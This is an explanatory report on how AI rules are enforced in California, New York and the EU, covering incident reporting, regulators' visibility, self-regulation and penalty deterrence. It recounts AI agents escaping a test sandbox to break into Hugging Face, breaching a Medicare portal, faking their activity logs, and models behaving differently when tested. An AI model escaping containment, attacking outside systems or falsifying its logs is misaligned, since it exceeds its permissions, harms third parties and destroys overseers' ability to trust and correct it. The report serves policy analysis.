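# Enforcing rules on highly capable AI, and the record of self-regulation in aviation, nuclear power and finance

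## What it takes to enforce a rule on AI

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) limits what AI companies and their systems may do, and enforcement is meant to make them comply. In late 2026, governments are choosing between four approaches. They can pass binding laws and give a public agency the power to punish violations. They can hand the job to an industry body supervised by an agency. They can accept the companies' own promises. Or they can leave AI to markets and trust customers, competitors and insurers to discipline careless companies.

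The United States is debating all of these at once. Bills and drafts now circulating in Congress, which the Democrats take over in January, would set federal safety standards, require continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models and make incident reports mandatory, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). President Donald Trump prefers "self-policing", and in September executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with him. Two months earlier, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that his administration was considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Most other governments have written a good deal about AI but made little of it binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in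 Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identified were in binding law.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets the legal threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that pursues complex goals over time, using outside tools, with limited human oversight. While a chatbot answers a question, an agent with a web browser and a command line can take on a task, plan the steps, write and run the code, and try another route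 when the first one fails. By December 2026, AP reports, frontier models solve complex, multi-step problems expertly and on their own, and write internal code at the companies that build them. They have also broken into other organisations' computers without being told to.

The best-known break-in happened in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents found an unknown flaw in the only service connecting their closed test environment to the outside. They moved from machine to machine until they reached the open internet, then entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, where the test answers might have been stored. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within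 hours. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part.

### One rule, five steps

Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, divided a regulator's enforcement work into detecting bad conduct, developing tools against it, applying them, assessing whether they worked and modifying them. To enforce a single rule, someone has to say what is forbidden, detect a breach, attribute it to somebody, impose a consequence and get the conduct corrected. Failure at any step stops the process, so if each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of breaches would be corrected.

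One simple rule is that a developer must report a serious incident to the government within 15 days. SB 53 has contained such a rule since January 2026. The EU's AI Act sets the same basic deadline for AI systems in high-risk uses (European Commission, *Article 73*), but EU lawmakers have postponed the Act's high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028.

The trouble starts with the word "serious". SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

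- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's trained parameters without authorisation, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The statute reserves that term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception do not count.

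The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's emergency services office, said at a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

That reading is disputable. KQED attributed the outcome partly to the statute's exception for evaluations, but that exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. An official who wanted the report could have invoked the fourth category, but would then have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is hard to show for an attack on a website.

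The deception clause is also the only trigger in either law that clearly works before anyone comes to harm, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). The same paper explains that waiting for harm suits AI badly because the injury occurs far from the developer's own systems. A developer may see its model help somebody with a weapon, or discover that a thief has copied the model, and never learn what happened next. A looser definition also has a drawback, since an office that receives every minor fault will struggle to find the grave ones. Congress may try one anyway. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to widen incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

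Enforcement also requires detecting incidents. In California, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents loosely discovers few incidents and has few to report. OpenAI admitted after the break-in that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own.

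The state sees even less. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot compare the reports filed with the incidents they know about. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". In November the state alleged that OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than the company had disclosed publicly, and it emerged only after the attorney general opened an investigation.

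For several days in July, nobody could be held responsible for a recorded attack on Hugging Face, until OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing and came forward. Attribution will often be harder. One company may train the model, a second may build the agent on top of it and a third may put the agent to work. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties which depend on each company passing information to the next work poorly when responsibility is divided this way. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and alter its trained parameters, the person running the agent may be unknown to all three. Falsified logs make attribution harder still, because investigators rely on logs to establish who did what.

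Under European law, a company cannot delay reporting a harmful AI incident for months while it studies the cause. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. It may file an incomplete report first.

Even when the state has defined a breach, found it and traced it to a company, the penalty may be small. Under SB 53, the penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Every frontier developer must report, but the penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

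Baldwin and Black (2008) observed that British courts often set fines too low to deter a calculating offender. They also noted that a sanction such as revoking a major utility's licence can be so heavy that nobody believes the regulator will use it. Even an agency with suitable powers may hold back because it lacks the evidence to escalate or fears the political reaction.

On 16 November, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law rather than its AI statute. The Unfair Competition Law is a general prohibition on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the state is seeking civil penalties and a court order changing how the company operates. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a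 problem every major AI lab has identified.

The request for a court order belongs to the last step, correction. A company can pay a fine and leave its model unchanged. European law requires a company that has reported an incident to investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until the company has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could spoil later analysis of the causes. The authority then has seven days to take its own measures. SB 53 requires much less. The emergency services office must review the report, but the reporting provisions do not oblige the developer to repair anything. The nearest equivalent is the duty of large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which must describe how they respond to incidents.

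In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost every body set up to evaluate AI lacks the power to act on its findings.

### The company and the system

At each of these steps, the law applies to a company. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person", a legal term that includes corporations. Enforcers can put pressure on a corporation because it has money and a reputation to lose, and employees who can testify, resign in protest or go to prison.

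An AI system owns nothing a court could take and has no career to ruin. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, told KQED that if a foreign state had done to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did, the act would probably have been a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and would eventually have led to an indictment or sanctions. Prosecutors cannot indict a model, so SB 53 places the legal duties on the developer, although its definition of catastrophic risk covers conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

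A rule normally reaches an AI system in two stages. The state acts on the company, and the company acts on the system by training it, filtering its output, limiting which machines it can reach, monitoring it and shutting it down. Either stage can fail on its own. A company may have firm control of its models but choose to ignore the law, or it may want to comply and find that it can't. OpenAI told its models to hack, but it did not tell them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

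Heavier penalties strengthen the first link. They help with the second only as far as money and management attention can solve the technical problem, and it is unclear how far that is. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, complained after the break-in that OpenAI did not know how to stop its models from doing it again. OpenAI says it has since strengthened safeguards across its research systems, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

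Most existing rules barely cover the second link. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act is based on the assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, which is doubtful for an agent that plans and adapts. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions concern how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Regulators can enforce prohibitions on use only after harm has occurred.

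### Four kinds of self-regulation

Self-regulation is any arrangement in which firms, individually or as a group, write the rules that bind them, check that they are followed, or enforce them. A scheme can leave one of these jobs to industry and the others to public authorities.

| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | The firm, or several firms together | The firm, or an auditor it hires | Nobody, apart from customers and public opinion |
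| Delegated certification | A public regulator | The firm's own staff, on the regulator's behalf | The regulator |
| Peer inspection | An industry association | Experts from competing or fellow firms | Fellow firms, through pressure and loss of standing |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | A private industry body, under a public agency | The body's own examiners | The body, with the agency above it |

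The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary promise. The signatories agreed to bring in an "independent external auditor", but the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord makes failures more likely to be detected but attaches no legal consequence to them.

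The other three forms come from older industries. Under delegated certification, for example, aircraft makers have long employed people who approve parts of the makers' designs for the aviation regulator. Bank rules divide the work similarly when they let a bank calculate its own risk, which determines how much capital it must hold. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. FINRA is a supervised SRO. Of the private checkers in the table, only an SRO can itself fine a member or expel it from the business. That power explains much of the SRO model's appeal to people who want an AI regulator quickly and doubt that a government agency could hire the necessary experts.

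Researchers who have studied self-regulation in other industries are wary of relying on it alone. Davies and Smakman (2024) compared British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions in *New rules?* and concluded that industry-led or voluntary schemes are "no substitute" for public regulators with real enforcement powers. Steele (2026) supports a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations in AI, under public oversight that they cannot replace, in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*.

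## What regulators can see of AI development

Most of what a regulator knows about a frontier model, including what it learns from incident reports, comes from the company that built it. California and New York require large frontier developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers need not attach their test data or raw incident logs, and that neither state can independently check the summary.

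A regulator can choose what to ask in a formal information request, but the company writes the answers. Requests work best when officials already suspect something specific, because they can't ask for a document they don't know exists.

A model evaluation depends less on the company's word, because the regulator or an expert it appoints runs the tests. But it covers one version of a model in one setting, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The regulator also needs access to the model, and until August 2026 European officials relied on companies' goodwill for that. In May, a European Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had offered access to its new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access (The Star, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*, 2026). The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to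 Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

Employees can report things that no outsider would think to ask about, such as a test result that management left out of a summary. But speaking up is voluntary and puts their careers at risk. SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and New York's law, the RAISE Act, has no equivalent protection. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, has opened an anonymous inbox for engineers, contractors and compliance staff. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the Office's complaints form for the general public is not anonymous and does not cover the duties of model developers. Companies that build products on another firm's model can complain about that firm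 through a separate channel.

Outside researchers, customers and journalists see only what leaves the company. They can test a released model. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents because the agents attacked Hugging Face. If a model never leaves the developer's network, outsiders can't examine it unless the developer gives them access.

Officials may learn of an incident late even when an AI agent reaches systems outside its developer's own. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

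The European record is mixed. In July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about that month's break-ins before going public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of another OpenAI security incident, the RubyGems incident, but that the company had filed no formal report on it (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". This requirement is separate from the postponed provision on high-risk uses. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future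 incidents may not be.

### Models that stay inside the company

In internal deployment, a developer uses a model within its own organisation, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. These models often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Internal deployment lacks market signals such as user complaints and competitors' scrutiny.

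Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules: the EU's AI Act with its voluntary Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. They found three gaps, in the scope of the rules, their timing and the information that reaches the regulator.

The federal bill has the widest gap in scope. It would forbid developers to deploy a model that breaks its requirements, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could therefore use a non-compliant model internally for years without triggering the ban. The California and New York laws cover internal use and require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that term. European law probably reaches furthest, since it covers AI systems that a company puts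 into service for its own use, except those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that most internal models would fall under it once the developer connects them to tools and infrastructure, but no court has tested that reading.

The timing gap arises because an internal model has no release date. A team tries it out, comes to rely on it, gives it more permissions and trains it further on company data. None of these steps clearly counts as deployment, so laws that require an assessment before deployment have no definite point at which to apply.

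To demand documents from a company, a regulator has to know that the law covers it, but the company holds the facts that would settle this, such as how much computing power it used and what its models can do. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and even a model's parameters, but they would first have to know which companies to ask. New York reduces the problem by requiring large frontier developers to register and to renew every two years. California has no register. In Europe, a developer must write a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. If it doesn't market the model, the authorities mainly receive the developer's safety framework, which describes procedures in general terms.

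Kwon and Casper analysed the wording of the laws as of January 2026, when regulators had little experience of applying them. Later events fit their analysis, as California had to open an investigation to learn how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

### Why thresholds and test dates go stale

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Such a threshold is useful because a company can calculate in advance whether the law applies. But a developer can also make a model more capable without further training, and these improvements don't count toward the threshold. For example, it can give the model a command line, let it work longer on each problem, or have several copies divide a task between them.

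A test on a single date has a similar weakness because it misses later changes. If a developer tests a model's hacking skill in January and then updates the model ten times, raising its score by 5 percent each time, no single update looks important, but the final score is 63 percent higher than in the January report.

The EU's Code of Practice tries to address this by requiring developers who sign it to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has new tools or more computing power to run on. But the developer judges which changes are material. California and New York likewise let each large developer set its own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures, with the quarterly summaries as a backstop.

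Kwon and Casper set out several alternatives. A law could require a new assessment whenever a model shows certain abilities or is put to certain kinds of work. It could also cap the total computing power a developer may use to run a model before complying, which is easier to verify but a less accurate measure of the danger. Or it could make developers keep a continuous, auditable record of every modification. This record would suit constantly changing models best, because an inspector could reconstruct a series of small updates afterwards. It would need protection from the models themselves, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs.

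### The EU's first information requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them three weeks later, to request information from AI developers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the Office, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's account on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right. Euractiv had already published an interview about the requests on 26 August with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

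The Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said not every developer received these questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to MLex, and included Chinese firms, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

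The companies had a legal duty to answer the letters, although accounts differ on this. The letters concerned general-purpose AI *models*. Under the Act's provision for these models, the provider "shall supply the information requested", according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The confusion probably comes from the letters' heading, which Mätzler gives as "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may decline a "simple" request under the separate rules for AI *systems*.

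Each request must also state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't reply, the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company for ignoring that one. A company may therefore face a fine sooner for a false answer than for no answer.

In October, the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and had announced no violations, Arab48 reported. That month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office was looking into the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The Office had asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all, according to Constantin's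 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The scope gap arises again here, because it is unclear whether the Act's rules for models extend to one that escapes from a test environment.

If the answers do not satisfy the Office, it can evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Office demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, which can include the source code, the model's parameters and the machines it runs on. The Commission may also order the developer to switch off any logging of the officials' activity, so that the company cannot study the tests. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

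These are strong powers for a small office. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With its present staff, the Office can hardly supervise every company closely. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that has urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

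### Can anyone verify frontier development?

Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, doubts that any inspectorate could do for AI what international inspectors do for nuclear technology. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, he starts with the physical traces that a weapons programme leaves. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs enrichment plants or reactors, which satellites can spot, and rare materials, which inspectors can weigh and count. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and large trials or a sudden vaccination campaign may reveal a programme.

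Koonin finds nothing comparable in AI. The chips are sold commercially, the main methods are published openly, and "a bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory". In Koonin's example, an outside observer could not tell whether rented cloud computers were training a model with 70 billion parameters or forecasting the weather. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds and send it across the world.

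But this example falls well short of the frontier. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, that is roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of California's threshold of 10^26. Reaching the threshold requires computing on an industrial scale. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 8,000 years. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 chips, which would draw more than 20 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips reduce the number needed, but leading developers also train well beyond the threshold.

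Training a frontier model takes a large data centre filled with specialised chips. Few companies can design these chips, and a single firm, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures most of them, so governments can trace large purchases. The data centre also needs land, cooling and a substantial power connection. A regulator with access to sales records and electricity contracts could draw up a fairly complete list of the companies able to train a frontier model in its territory. This would go a long way towards solving the problem Kwon and Casper describe, that officials have to know whom to ask before they can ask anything.

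Such a list would not show what the chips are used for. Koonin is right that a building full of chips looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model, running an old one or serving advertisements. To find out, officials have to go inside or obtain the operator's records. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. As training methods improve, a given capability takes fewer chips to produce, so one that requires a giant data centre this year may later need only a modest one.

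Koonin argues mainly against attempts to control AI worldwide, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Within the United States, Koonin wants frontier developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents that a government body can inspect in confidence. Developers would also be in continuous contact with that body, as banks are with their examiners. Koonin warns that such duties can decay into "compliance theater", but the proposal would still give an American regulator more information than the quarterly summaries California receives now.

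### Open-weight and foreign models

Koonin also objects that banks cannot escape their supervisors, because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to use.

A developer that moves abroad is still subject to the AI Act if it places a model on the European market, which is why the Commission could write to firms in America and China. The Commission's leverage is its power to shut a model out of that market, so it has none if the developer sells nothing in Europe or keeps its best model for its own use abroad. Officials also cannot enter a foreign data centre without the consent of the government there, which is unlikely to give it if it regards its AI companies as a strategic asset.

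Developers still have legal obligations after they publish a model. The EU exempts some open models from certain paperwork, Arab48 notes, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk, the category for the most capable models. But developers cannot monitor, repair or recall the copies that others download. Anyone with enough technical skill can remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines, and the developer will not report any incident that results because it will not know about it.

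Open-weight models weaken the case for monitoring compute. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so controls on large clusters may delay new models but do little about copies of models already released. A regulator that monitors only the biggest data centres will miss a small group running a modified copy, although it may still notice anyone trying to run thousands of agents at once.

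Publication does let officials download a model and test it for as long as they like, without asking the company for permission or telling it which tests they ran. They lack this advantage with closed models.

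## What fines, lawsuits and stop orders can do

Detecting a breach achieves little if the company loses nothing by it. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated lawbreaking as a calculation in which offenders weigh what they gain against the punishment they risk. For a company that cares only about its average profit, punishment deters a breach when

p × F > g

Here g is the company's gain from breaking the rule, F is the penalty, and p is the probability that the company has to pay it, so p × F is the expected penalty. Every step of enforcement affects p. If officials detect half of all breaches and win half the cases they bring, p is one quarter, and the penalty has to be more than four times the gain for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

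Often the gain is money saved on precautions. In that case p also includes the chance that something goes wrong. Suppose that proper monitoring of AI agents costs $50 million a year, and that skipping it creates a 10 percent chance of an accident that would certainly come to light. The company is then better off, on average, skipping the monitoring if the penalty is below $500 million.

Becker's model implies that a state can save on inspectors by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. But a fine cannot take more than the offender owns. Steven Shavell applied this limit to accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes.

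Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that removes a 1 percent chance of a disaster doing $1 trillion of damage. The precaution would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth its cost to society. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Raising the penalty to $100 billion or $1 trillion would not change that incentive. Compulsory insurance might narrow the gap between the company's expected loss and society's, but only up to the sum an insurer is willing to cover.

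### Two ceilings and a $500 million gain

SB 53 penalises large frontier developers that withhold a required document, make a prohibited false or misleading statement, fail to report an incident or depart from their own safety framework. The penalty, up to $1 million, depends on the severity of the violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025).

Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's (2025) analysis of the bill. SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximums would have been $100 million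 and $300 million.

A disaster that meets SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold would cost at least a thousand times the law's maximum penalty. The gap makes some sense because the penalties are mainly for withholding information, making false statements and breaking promises, and victims of a disaster would sue for damages under other laws. But the promises are meant to prevent such disasters, and the penalty for breaking one is very small.

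The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds for a fine, listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, include breaking the EU AI Act's rules, giving misleading information and ignoring a measure that the Commission has requested.

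Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $1 million every eight minutes.

The maximum European fine for Anthropic is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags far behind the company's current gains when revenue grows quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $5.6 billion, which would make the maximum fine in 2026 about $168 million. The growth rates that Fortune reported imply revenue of about $16 billion for the first half of 2026. If the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

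Suppose a developer earns an extra $500 million by releasing a model before completing the tests a rule requires. That is less than three days' revenue for Anthropic.

| Penalty | Highest fine | Probability of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| AI Act, turnover below €500 million | €15 million | Even certainty is not enough |
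| AI Act, turnover of $5.6 billion | $168 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| AI Act, turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | Above 33 percent |

Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to prove more than 500 violations, each warranting the maximum fine, to make the release unprofitable. Under the AI Act, a fine can deter a very large developer if the company thinks it has at least a one-in-three chance of paying.

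Those figures overstate the AI Act's deterrent effect. If the Commission imposes half the maximum, the required probability doubles to about 66 percent. Delay also weakens a fine. A company that earns 15 percent a year on its capital will value a $1.5 billion fine due in three years at about $1 billion today, which raises the required probability to about 50 percent. Detection at that rate is far from certain. AI firms have often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

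The formula leaves out other reasons to comply. Managers may obey a law because it is the law, or because a public finding against them would alarm customers, investors and staff. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, that reaction probably matters more than a $1 million penalty, but only if the finding becomes public and people care about it.

### From advice to exclusion

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different way to use sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), picturing enforcement as a pyramid. At the broad base, where most cases should end, the regulator advises and persuades. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator sends a warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then seeks a criminal one. Near the top it suspends the company's licence, and at the peak it revokes the licence. When the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

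They reasoned that companies break rules for different reasons. Some don't understand the rule, some lack the skill to comply, and some calculate that breaking it is profitable. A regulator that starts with heavy fines antagonises companies that would have cooperated, while one that relies only on persuasion invites the calculating ones to exploit it. Persuasion is more effective when backed by a credible threat of severe penalties, because the company knows what may follow.

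The AI Act has most of these levels. The Commission can ask for information, evaluate a model, request changes, impose a fine and restrict access to the European market. SB 53's own penalty provision allows only a fine, so an attorney general who wants a stronger remedy has to look for one in another law.

At the upper levels, an order to stop has two advantages over a fine. It can take effect before anyone is hurt, so it doesn't depend on whether the company could pay for the damage. It also costs the company more as the product becomes more valuable, so legislators don't have to guess the right amount in advance. Based on Fortune's figures, Anthropic took in roughly $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. If an order removed models that produced a tenth of those sales, the company would lose about $230 million in sales over 18 days.

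Stop orders have their own weaknesses. An order that only bars outside customers still lets the developer run the model internally, and no order can recall the copies of an open-weight model. Customers who have done nothing wrong also lose a tool they may rely on, which is partly why regulators hesitate to issue such orders.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives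 people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It also said its tests had shown no long-range autonomy. But OpenAI has no definitive test for this ability and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

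Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. That demand seems modest because SB 53 lets a developer choose its own framework and change it when it needs to. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" for that reason.

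The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the complaint had become public by early December 2026, so the legal question remains open.

The case shows a difficulty in making companies' own promises binding. OpenAI wrote the rule, explained what it meant, designed the tests and judged the results. To win in court, the state would have to show that OpenAI had misread its own document, and it could then collect at most $1 million for a single violation. Developers that foresee such disputes have a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate.

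### Eighteen days of export controls

The federal government moved much faster in June 2026. Anthropic had widely released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of its more advanced model, Mythos 5. The company gave few customers access to Mythos because it feared misuse for hacking. On 12 June, within a week of Fable's release, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using either model, and the company took both offline. The directive was the most significant step the US government had yet taken to restrict access to advanced models, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

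Export controls require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. An online service cannot easily check every user's nationality, which is probably why Americans also lost access to the models under an order about foreigners.

Washington had long used these powers on chips and other hardware. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as their first major use against AI models themselves. Officials worried that military and intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. But the Commerce Department never explained the controls, according to the headline of Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). Zafar also notes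 that the controls came after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

On 26 June the department relaxed the order to let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of "trusted" American organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

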